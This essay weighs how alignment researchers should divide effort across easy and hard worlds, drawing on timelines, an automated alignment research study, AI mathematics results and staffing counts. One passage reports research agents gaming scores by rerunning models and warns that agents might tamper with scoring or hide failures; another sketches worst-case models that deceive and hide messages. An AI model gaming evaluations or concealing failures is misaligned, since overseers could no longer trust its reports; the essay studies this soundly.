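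The argument's main premise is that a very hard problem need not be hard to recognise as one. The failures pessimists expect, such as deception or a sudden jump in abilities, might appear in small systems that are far from dangerous. Researchers could turn vague expectations into predictions about such systems, or try to build a model that manipulates its own training. If alignment is extremely hard, they may even be able to prove it or demonstrate striking failures.

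Knowing the answer would affect more than how researchers are divided among agendas. If alignment is hard and powerful AI is close, there isn't enough time to solve the problem, and the most useful thing researchers can do is discover this and convince companies and governments to stop development. That requires evidence that persuades people outside the field. The figure of 50 researchers includes only the gain from switching agendas, so it could be too low if the field's findings might lead to a halt.

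The argument's author was only about 60% confident in it, and conceded that earlier efforts to find predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagree had not gone particularly well. Its main premise also has a problem, because a hard world is one where experiments on weaker models mislead. Researchers who find no alarming behaviour in small systems have therefore learned little about whether they are in a hard world. Finding alarming behaviour would tell them much more, though an optimist could still reply that developers will patch the failure, as they have patched others.

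Another way to learn is to work on the easier problems first and see how quickly progress comes. A reply to the argument tentatively attributes this approach to Olah. It takes little extra effort, because the work is useful anyway. It fails if the problems only appear to be solved, or if one missing idea blocks all progress beyond a certain point.

### Deadlines

Researchers often can't speed up theory by dividing it among more people, because each result depends on the last. Suppose a theory needs five steps, which people must complete in order and which take two years each on average. A method for an easier world needs only one such step. If the time each step takes is random, with the same chance of completion in any month, the chances of finishing are:

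| Years until the deadline | One step: chance of finishing | Lost by starting a year late | Five steps: chance of finishing | Lost by starting a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 24 points | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 92% | 5 points | 11% | 6 points |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4 points | 56% | 9 points |
| 20 | Over 99% | Almost nothing | 97% | 1 point |

With two years left, nearly everything depends on the quick method, and this year's work on the theory adds almost nothing (its θ in the earlier formula is close to zero). With ten years left, delaying the theory by a year loses 9 points, while delaying the quick method loses less than half a point, so work on the theory should start now and the quick method can wait. With five years left, the two are about equally urgent.

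Long timelines favour theory for other reasons too. A larger future workforce can do the quick work later, when researchers will also know more about the systems they need to align. Methods built for today's models may be obsolete by then, whereas a worst-case theory should not depend on what those systems look like. Theory also requires early steps that hiring more researchers near the end cannot replace.

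Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap is due to definitions, since an AI that can build its successor might arrive well before one that meets the institute's standard. But the gap matters for the five-step theory, which has almost no chance of being finished by a 2028 deadline and is nearly certain to be finished by a 2050 one.

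Someone unsure between such deadlines should average the theory's chances of arriving in time for each one, rather than use the average deadline. If deadlines of 2 years and 20 years are equally likely, the average chance is 49%, compared with 64% for the average deadline of 11 years. Nearly all of the 49% comes from the later deadline, so the case for funding this theory depends on long timelines as well as on alignment being hard. Funders should multiply the payoff by the probability that both are true, and people who think alignment is hard often expect short timelines.

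### Research done by AI

AI systems are starting to do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten common faults in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

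For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of published methods, chose an approach, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new training had closed. A model that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The rules excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and barred agents from using benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model.

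Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, their top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 human researchers who had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents found a better method than the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

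The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic's widest reported gap, 85% against 20% on deception, is between the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, and the average human proposal. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

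Human ideas were not more valuable as starting points either. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea scored about the same as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents mostly refined methods that researchers already favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on correcting all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues judged the outcome on the same simulated conversations the agent was using to improve its score, so the 65% figure is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

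The agents also cheated at times. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance, though none of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that optimize harder for high scores might tamper with the scoring or hide their failures.

All ten faults show up in tests and respond to more training, as we would expect in an easy world. AI agents have also worked on intermediate-world problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier study in which agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents that work as a way of scaling up scalable oversight.

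#### Should people move to work that is hard to measure?

Cheap AI labour makes research for the easier worlds less neglected. If agents increase tenfold the total effort that will have gone into easy-world methods by the deadline, another human researcher-year there is worth a tenth as much under logarithmic returns. One could infer that people should leave this work to AI and concentrate on problems where success is hard to measure.

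The August study gives this some support. Agents had hundreds of chances to improve because each trial took about half an hour and ended with a score. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They also expect some serious failures to emerge only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine the results.

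However, lower returns in an easy world do not raise returns in a hard one. If nobody has a promising approach to the hard world, a researcher who leaves benchmark work to focus on it may accomplish little. Hard-to-measure work also includes much that would be useful in a world of intermediate difficulty, such as testing whether overseers can trust answers they can't check. The researcher may do more good with that work than with pure theory.

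#### Will AI make theory cheap too?

The opposite inference is that AI will soon do theory too, at a much lower cost than human theorists. This would change the calculation about deadlines. Five dependent steps can't be done at once however many people work on them, but faster researchers can shorten each one. If AI cut the average step from two years to two months, the chance of finishing the five-step theory within two years would rise from 0.4% to 99%.

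Recent results in mathematics make this more plausible. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, reported that a model whose training began on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with a much larger release, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

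Independent mathematicians have checked little of this work. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and a construction in two papers that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

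The release also includes little information about how often the model fails. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to publish the thousands it could not solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem it fails on. If it fails mainly on problems that need new techniques, its successes are a poor guide to how well it would do on hard-world alignment, which needs new techniques too. Scientific American found that an earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019, and described the model's advantage as patience in assembling existing pieces.

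Mathematics is also unusually good training material. TechSpot points out that a model can learn from repeated attempts when each one clearly passes or fails, and that this is harder where correctness is less clear-cut. Some alignment theory also allows clear checks. Parts of ARC's agenda, for example, could become precise conjectures for an AI to prove or refute. But somebody first has to decide which conjectures would make a system safe if they were true, and no program can check that decision. There is weak evidence that AI may help with this too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the release, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this.

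Formal proof does have an advantage over other research that people might hand to AI. In a hard world, the AIs doing the research might themselves be misaligned, and their advice on safety would be worth little. A computer-checked proof can be trusted whoever wrote it, provided that it proves what people think it proves. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that this condition can fail. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably harmless there. In a safety argument, a mismatch could lead developers to rely on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

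If AI does greatly speed up theoretical work, success in a hard world becomes more likely, but another human theorist becomes less useful. Suppose people have put 10 researcher-years into a hard-world agenda and AI adds the equivalent of 990 more before the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, one more human year of the same work is then worth a hundredth of what it was. This doesn't apply to work that AI can't do or that people can't trust it to do, such as stating what a safe system must satisfy and confirming that a proof concerns that statement. Without that work, a thousand researcher-years of AI work could go into proving the wrong thing. A funder who expects AI to speed up theory this much therefore has reason to hire fewer people to prove theorems, but not to delay hiring people for these other tasks.

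## Neglected or unproductive: two explanations of thin staffing

Someone who thinks alignment is probably hard, and sees few people preparing for that, can run the earlier calculation backwards. They take the current division of researchers and ask how much less tractable hard-world research would have to be for that division to be right.

### How large a gap the staffing implies

With logarithmic returns and equal value of success, the best amount of effort in each world is proportional to credence × tractability. Let c be the credence in hard worlds and s the share of all effort so far that has gone into them. The division is right only if hard-world work is less tractable than other work by a factor of:

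(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ (s ÷ (1 − s))

Suppose c is 60% and s is 10%. The first bracket is 1.5 and the second is one ninth, so hard-world work has to be 13.5 times less tractable. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a survey or headcount.

| Credence in hard worlds | Gap if they have 30% of effort | 10% of effort | 5% of effort | 1% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 42 |
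| 60% | 3.5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 149 |
| 75% | 7 | 27 | 57 | 297 |
| 90% | 21 | 81 | 171 | 891 |

Anyone who thinks the true tractability gap is smaller should want more people working on hard worlds. For example, if c is 60%, s is 10% and hard-world work is a fifth as tractable as other work, the next researcher adds 2.7 times as much by working on hard worlds as by working elsewhere.

The answer depends heavily on the return curves. The gap here is how many times less a researcher would add in the hard world than in the other if both had equal numbers of people. For the same 60% and 10%, the gap must be only 4.5 with square-root returns, but about 120 with curves that flatten quickly (η = 2).

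Kwa expects the tractability of most soluble problems to fall within a hundredfold range, which extends only tenfold below his baseline. A 13.5-fold gap is much smaller than the full range, but if work for milder worlds is at the baseline, hard-world work falls just below the range, since doubling the effort would solve only about 0.7% of the problem. Both kinds of work fit within the range only if milder-world work is more tractable than the baseline. Some gaps in the table exceed a hundredfold, so they are too wide for both to fit wherever milder-world work falls.

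People who defend thin staffing therefore usually need a more specific reason than the problem's difficulty. They can say that the problem may be insoluble, that nobody has a plan of attack, or that no solution will arrive in time. They don't have to be nearly certain of any of these. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is soluble, a one-in-three chance that someone will then find a workable approach, and a 45% chance that the approach will deliver before the deadline. Multiplied together, these give a 7.5% chance of success. If hard-world work would otherwise be as tractable as the rest, these doubts make it about one-thirteenth as tractable.

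So a 10% share could be right, but we can't infer from the calculation why the share is 10%. People may have judged the returns correctly, or they may have drifted away from hard problems for reasons unrelated to returns.

### The case for neglect

Researchers use the term "streetlighting" for choosing problems because progress on them is easy, whether or not they matter. The term refers to an old joke in which a drunk man who lost his keys in the park looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

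In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, the alignment theorist John Wentworth wrote that the large majority of people in AI safety were tackling easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He took this as given, referred readers elsewhere for his objections to particular agendas, and focused on how the field could have ended up this way.

#### Selection among researchers

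Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and continues with funders' support.

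In Wentworth's view, Bob has done nothing about any likely bottleneck. But funders can easily see that he has made progress on something, and they can hardly measure how much it helps humanity survive. If this happens across a whole field, most of its members end up working on easy problems. Wentworth points out that the easy problems might still be the right ones, because this selection happens whether they are or not.

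Departures alone could produce the 10% share. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive each year and follow the credence-weighted rule, so that 60 start on hard-world problems. If 67.5% of the people on those problems leave each year, compared with 5% of everyone else, the field settles at about 89 people on hard-world problems and 800 on the rest. The first leaving rate is 13.5 times the second, which is also how many times more tractable the other problems would have to be to justify the 10% share. Someone who looks only at headcount therefore can't tell whether the field has judged returns correctly or keeps losing the people who work on hard-world problems.

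#### Selection by companies

Wentworth applies the same model to AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy consults two thinkers. One believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views, read generously, sometimes allow for racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than the original.

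This kind of selection can distort credences as well as staffing. If companies prefer to hire and promote people who expect alignment to be easy, their staff will report low credence in hard worlds when surveyed. The mismatch between that credence and the companies' allocation of effort will then look small, even if it would look large using the credences of an unselected group of researchers.

#### Flinching away

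Selection takes time, but Wentworth sees newcomers drift towards easy problems from the start. His example is Carol, who also begins with ELK. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then be unable to detect problems, so they couldn't fix them by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier.

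According to Wentworth, Carol flinches away from the harder problem before she has a justification for avoiding it. She may then add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help align near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often she doesn't think about how to justify her choice, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

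The selection effect would be stronger if newcomers also flinched from hard-world problems at the start. If only 20 of every 100 newcomers began on these problems, yearly leaving rates of 45% there and 20% elsewhere would be enough to keep the share of researchers working on them at 10%.

### The case for low returns

About a year later, a critic reviewing Wentworth's post repeated an objection from the original discussion, that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The critic agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy, but thought most of the post amounted to someone who likes physics-style research complaining that other people have different tastes.

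The drunk in the joke knows that he lost his keys in the park, so searching under the light is pointless however well he can see. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 60% chance that they are in the park and a 40% chance that they are under the light. An hour spent searching the right place would find them half the time under the light, but only one time in twenty in the park. Searching under the light then has a 20% chance of success, and searching the park has a 3% chance. Wentworth's metaphor fits people who are nearly certain that milder-world methods will fail. Someone with 40% credence in milder worlds can work on those methods without making the drunk's mistake.

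Hamming gave a similar reason for avoiding time travel and antigravity, in the passage that Kwa quotes: "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack." His "important" includes tractability. The ITN framework separates the two, so antigravity would count as enormously important there. Applied to alignment, his remark is a reason not to assign people to a problem directly while nobody can say what they would do first. It doesn't establish whether anyone has looked hard enough for an attack, and Wentworth's complaint is partly that people stop looking after a few seconds.

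*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, is sceptical of Christiano's attempt to solve alignment through mathematical arguments, because basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical and often came from crude hacks. It expects alignment to go the same way. This is mainly an argument for lower credence in hard worlds, since empirical methods don't succeed in those worlds. It also bears somewhat on tractability within a hard world, where theorists would have to produce the kind of result that has rarely helped anyone build a neural network.

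#### Disagreement about the hard part

Theorists also disagree about what the hard problems are. A commenter replying to Wentworth noted that the lists he relies on differ, and that Christiano published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Most people's idea of the core problem must therefore be wrong, and someone who sticks to a wrong idea can spend years on an irrelevant question. The commenter guessed that such persistence had been as large a problem in the field's history as streetlighting, and pointed to leading agendas of 2018 that had since made little progress.

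How much this matters depends on the return curves. Under logarithmic returns, five rival accounts of the core problem with 12% credence each should get as much total effort as a single account with 60%, if all are equally tractable. But if an agenda needs a critical mass of people, five small groups may all be too small, in which case disagreement does lower returns.

#### Neglect as evidence

A shortage of people working on a problem can be a sign that it is intractable. A commenter on Kwa's essay argues that logarithmic returns do not hold for extremely neglected problems, because neglect may result from barriers that outsiders can't see. For example, rules on foreign funding might prevent someone with a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China from spending money on it. The commenter had also studied adaptation to extreme heat and decided that donors could not fund it because no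 organisation was working on it.

How much thin staffing should lower our estimate that a problem has a workable approach depends on how freely researchers move towards good opportunities. Suppose a hard problem has a 50% chance of having a workable approach. If researchers reliably find such approaches, perhaps 20% of problems that have one remain thinly staffed, compared with 80% of those that don't. Thin staffing should then lower the chance from 50% to 20%. If Wentworth is right about selection, however, 70% of problems with a workable approach might be thinly staffed, and the chance falls only to 47%. Neglect is therefore strong evidence against hard-world work only if the field allocates people fairly well, which the two sides dispute.

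Failed attempts are also evidence. Commenters on Kwa's essay discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%. Another replied that it could reasonably be lower if the student had tried every available tool and couldn't learn new ones. The first commenter agreed that this could be true for some problems, but thought real research might be more like the case where the student can keep learning, since a whole subfield seems less likely to get stuck than one student.

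Cotton-Barratt's model suggests that failure by itself counts less against a problem than people might expect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution taking between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, spread evenly over the logarithm, and a 50% chance that it has none. Each doubling of effort initially has a 3.8% chance of success. After 100 fruitless researcher-years, the chance that a solution exists has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the chance that the next doubling succeeds has risen to 5%. This is because failure has ruled out a quarter of the initial probability, which makes every remaining possibility proportionally more likely, including a solution within the next doubling. That doubling takes another 100 researcher-years, but the neglectedness term already counts that.

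Failure is stronger evidence when people had good reason to expect early success, or when repeated attempts meet the same obstacle. A funder should therefore ask theorists what stopped them as well as how long they tried.

### How well each explanation fits

Alice's departure fits both explanations. If hard-world work is neglected, the field lost someone who understood the problem, because neither she nor her funders could see any output, whereas if returns are low, she was right to leave. Wentworth's wording favours the second explanation in her case, because he says she was correct that she had no traction. His argument therefore holds only if someone else would have had traction.

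A few months may also be too short a test. According to one reply to Wentworth, Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Suppose someone suited to theory takes five years on average to make visible headway, with the same chance each month, and someone unsuited never does. Six months without headway would then lower the chance that Alice is suited from 50% to only about 48%. Those six months would be much stronger evidence that she is unsuited if, as Wentworth believes, suitable people see where to start almost at once.

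Bob's results are weak evidence too, because tractability is the share of the problem solved, which paper counts don't measure. In another invented example, Bob writes four papers a year, each of which raises the chance of success by 0.001 percentage points. A theorist has a one-in-ten chance each year of a result that would raise it by 0.1 points. The theorist's expected contribution is 0.01 points a year and Bob's is 0.004, yet after five years Bob has 20 papers and the theorist has probably produced nothing. Someone who judged by this record would wrongly conclude that theory has low returns. But someone who claims that theory has high returns can't point to results either.

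#### Can anyone test for flinching?

The flinching model is hard to test because Wentworth treats almost any reason for working on an easier problem as a rationalisation, and says that researchers who are argued out of one reason will find another. But some of those reasons may be correct. Marginal progress is very valuable in an intermediate world, and if AI can soon do reliable theory, aligning near-term AI is a sensible way to get that theory. Someone who holds such a view because it is true may give the same account of their work as someone who holds it to avoid being stuck on a harder problem.

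In the replies, one commenter asked whether flinching happens at all, since people who raise new difficulties usually win respect for it. Another answered that five years earlier researchers had said openly that the real problems were too difficult, and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work whose results others could easily recognise. But the sceptic said that nearly all the alignment researchers he knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked good by that standard. They were all describing people they knew, which may explain much of the disagreement.

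The sceptic also argued that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince these researchers that their agendas were doomed. The reply was that researchers usually defend their work as valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution, rather than claiming that it will solve alignment. That position is harder to refute, but a researcher who had reasoned correctly about marginal returns would also hold it.

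One defender of the model argued that flinching from hard problems distorts people's beliefs about AI, and that the distortion spreads. For example, someone attached to confining an AI in a sealed system may come to deny that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive, and will then miss the flaws in other plans that rely on the same assumption. If so, researchers who avoid hard problems should make related mistakes on questions outside their own agenda. A questionnaire could test this, though correlated mistakes might also come from shared training.

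#### Poor work and good work in the same field

Wentworth's critics also question what selection for easy work implies. Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing towards AGI, even though AI has progressed alarmingly fast. Poor work and bad incentives in a field therefore don't prove that it lacks good work.

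Wentworth agreed about the proportion of poor work but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most admired. Gao answered that the same had been true in AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and when an early paper on scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's size and its performance) appeared, almost nobody noticed it. The field advanced even though attention had gone to the wrong papers. This is only partly reassuring for alignment. People building more capable AI can discover which neglected idea was right by trying it, but if alignment is hard, that test may come too late.

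The exchange also showed that the result depends heavily on how research is classified. Wentworth did not count interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as streetlighting in the usual sense. He thought it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. If someone therefore counts a fifth of the field's effort as work on the hard world instead of the milder ones, the hard world's share rises from 10% to 30%, and the gap needed to justify that share falls from 13.5 to 3.5. The deadline, which is one of the reasons for low returns, then limits interpretability's value in a hard world.

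### Whether the recruits are the problem

Both explanations leave out differences between researchers. Wentworth thinks only some people can make progress on hard problems. In his account, physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them immediately, while most newcomers see none. He puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He blames the shortage on recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because the clubs mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He has tried training people instead and found no substitute for years of technical study.

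In the comments he explained that the main reason for choosing physicists was that they know many applied mathematical tools, not that they are intelligent. People usually start making progress on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know how to handle.

A reply from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, disputed the facts. Undergraduates had made up only about 20% of its participants in the previous four or so rounds, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. The later review also listed the background of MATS participants among Wentworth's errors. These figures weaken his account of where recruits come from, but they don't show that the recruits can make progress on hard problems, since a working software engineer may lack the same tools that a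 student lacks.

There is also little evidence that physicists do better. One commenter asked whether anyone had watched physics postdocs attempt the core problems, and whether they made progress or just persisted longer without it. The same commenter asked what had come out of ILIAD, the alignment theory conference Wentworth cited as an example. According to another reply, the work requires different skills: inventing new concepts, judging one's own ideas without outside feedback, and staying confused for years. Wentworth's own impression may also reflect a selection effect, because physicists who attend an alignment theory conference have probably already found something they want to try.

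Still, his claim shows how both main explanations could be partly right. Suppose that only 5 people in a field of 100 can achieve anything on hard-world problems, that they are as productive there as everyone is on milder ones, and that all 5 work there. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and credence in the hard world is 60%. Moving any of the other 95 to hard-world problems would achieve nothing, so the thin staffing is right given the field's current researchers. But a sixth suitable person would add about 28 times as much in the hard world as in the milder ones, because so few people there are competing for the same ideas. A funder who tested hard-world research by moving average researchers into it would conclude that returns were low, and would miss the much higher return from adding a suitable person.

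Differences in aptitude of that size are large but plausible. A commenter on Kwa's essay suggested that his argument about problems should also apply to people, which would make it surprising if personal fit varied by a factor of 100. The relevant comparison is between a person's productivity on hard-world problems and their productivity on other work, so a brilliant physicist who would be just as good at scalable oversight has no special reason to choose theory.

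Some suitable people may be available already. A doctoral student in field theory replied to Wentworth that they wanted to contribute but had no ideas for topics. They knew of no route except applying to MATS, which they feared would mean streetlighting. One commenter agreed, saying the programme would use up the student's energy and surround them with people doing easier work. In the MATS reply, people who run part of the pipeline disagreed about the value of mentors. But they accepted part of the selection model, conceding that new researchers should not have to compete for grants so early and that some need one or two years of funding without the pressure of six-month grants.

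### Evidence that would separate the explanations

What funders should do depends on which of the three explanations is right. If hard-world work is neglected, they should fund more of it. If returns are low for everybody, they should keep the current allocation. If the problem is recruitment, they should look for different people before spending much more. Four observations would help distinguish these explanations.

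| Observation | If the work is neglected | If returns are low | If recruits are unsuited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals without funding | Many | Few | Few, until recruitment changes |
| Progress per researcher added | High | Low, whoever joins | High for a few people, near zero for most |
| Why able people leave | Lack of money, pressure for quick results | They judge that the approaches fail | Few able people arrive at all |
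| What happens when money arrives | Capable groups form and make headway | Money goes unspent or brings little | Little changes until funders look elsewhere |

Good proposals that nobody will fund are the most direct evidence of neglect, because each one is work that another researcher could do. But it is hard to agree on which proposals are good. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant doubted that any large funder could tell who was really attempting the hard problem. Another proposed asking forecasters to predict how much MIRI would like a piece of research five years later, and funding whatever scored above average. That would reward slow work that looks unimpressive at first, but only by MIRI's standards, so people who disagree with MIRI about the problem would have no reason to accept the result.

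Measuring progress per researcher by counting papers would repeat the mistake about Bob. Wentworth suggested asking whether a result would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem and many other things had changed. Failures need to be counted too, and several commenters urged researchers to publish theirs, since unreported failures make a problem look less crowded than it is. If 40 people have tried ELK and given up, an observer who knows of only 10 will overestimate how neglected it is and how novel the next attempt would be.

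People's stated reasons for leaving are hard to interpret. Someone who ran out of money may also have run out of ideas, and may find the first easier to admit. One commenter described several months-long attempts on the hard problems, alone and unfunded, each of which ended in burnout. That supports the neglect explanation, though nobody knows whether a salary and colleagues would have led to a solution. Departures also aren't independent. Another commenter thought that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If people left for that reason, their departures add little evidence beyond MIRI's original judgement.

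Adding new funding is the closest thing to an experiment for distinguishing neglect from unproductiveness, provided that funders wait long enough and look at who receives the money. Where no organisations exist, as with adaptation to extreme heat, people may need time to build groups that can use the first grants. Money can also attract researchers who describe their existing work in the language of hard problems. A grant programme that found no suitable applicants in its first year would be consistent with all three explanations. If a funder supported twenty people with the right background for five years, and they agreed at the end that every approach had failed for the same reason, it would be hard to keep attributing thin staffing to neglect.

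## What staffing, funding and results show

Two counts from 2025 give a rough idea of how many people work on each agenda. They measure different things and their figures are hundreds of people apart, but both show very few theorists.

### Two ways of counting researchers

According to one count, 620 people were doing technical AI safety work full-time at 68 active organisations, compared with about 300 people in 2022. Its compiler searched for AI safety groups on the web and with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated their staff. The count leaves out many researchers at universities and at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. A researcher at one of the listed centres said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

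The other count, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), is organized by agenda and covers about 70 of them over the twelve months to November 2025. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and estimated most agendas' staffing in full-time equivalents, often as ranges as wide as 1–10 or 10–100. They mostly found work that people had written up publicly, so they may have missed theorists who had not yet written anything up. The entries also contained some errors. After publication, the research company AE Studio pointed out that three of the titles listed under its name did not exist.

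| Kind of work | Arb's estimates, added up | Organisation count |
|---|---|---|
| Routine alignment training at AI companies | Over 500 | No separate figure |
| Interpretability | 380–930 | 122 |
| Evaluations and attacks on models | At least 360 | 100 |
| Theory | 14–73 | 12 |

Arb's totals are too high because it can list one person under several agendas. The organisation count puts each group in a single category, so it counts all 40 people it lists at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. The two counts disagree most about companies. The organisation count lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, whereas Arb puts more than 500 people across the industry on routine alignment training.

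The organisation count lists 12 of 620 people, or 2%, as working on theory. Arb's figures put the share at roughly 1–2%, although they include no estimate for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are. Neither count shows how funding is divided among agendas. Arb names funders for many agendas but does not collate public funding figures.

### Which agendas count as hard-world research

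Arb also labels many agendas with a "target case", the part of the range of difficulty where the agenda is supposed to help. The scheme comes from Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is honest and deception is hard to learn. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive without practice and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case covers everything in between. *Methodology*, a companion page to the review, calls these labels the team's "best guess".

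Between 230 and 690 people work on agendas labelled worst-case, or about 14–20% of Arb's total. That is roughly ten times the share for theory, because the label also covers AI control, debate and the reverse engineering of neural networks. But control suits a world of intermediate difficulty, and so do debate and inspecting a model's internals, which are at levels 4 and 6 on the ten-level scale.

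Reverse engineering could reasonably be classified as research for a hard world or not. Current tools would probably fail in such a world, but a complete account of what a network computes might be the kind of fundamental understanding it requires. Arb estimates that 100–200 people work on reverse engineering, more than on all of theory.

The choice matters a great deal for the earlier calculation of how much less tractable hard-world research must be to justify its staffing. With 60% credence in hard worlds and logarithmic returns, the gaps are:

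| What counts as hard-world research | Share of researchers | Tractability gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything with the worst-case label, higher share | 20% | 6 |
| Everything with the worst-case label, lower share | 14% | 9 |
| Theory only, higher share | 2% | 74 |
| Theory only, lower share | 1% | 149 |

Unlike a sixfold gap, a 74-fold gap needs a specific explanation. The counts show that few people work on theory, but not why.

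### Effort so far, in person-years

The calculation should use total past effort instead of current staff. A forum post from early 2026 estimates that total and compares it with the landmarks on Olah's spectrum. Its author asked Claude and ChatGPT for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of the order of magnitude.

| Effort | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
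| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
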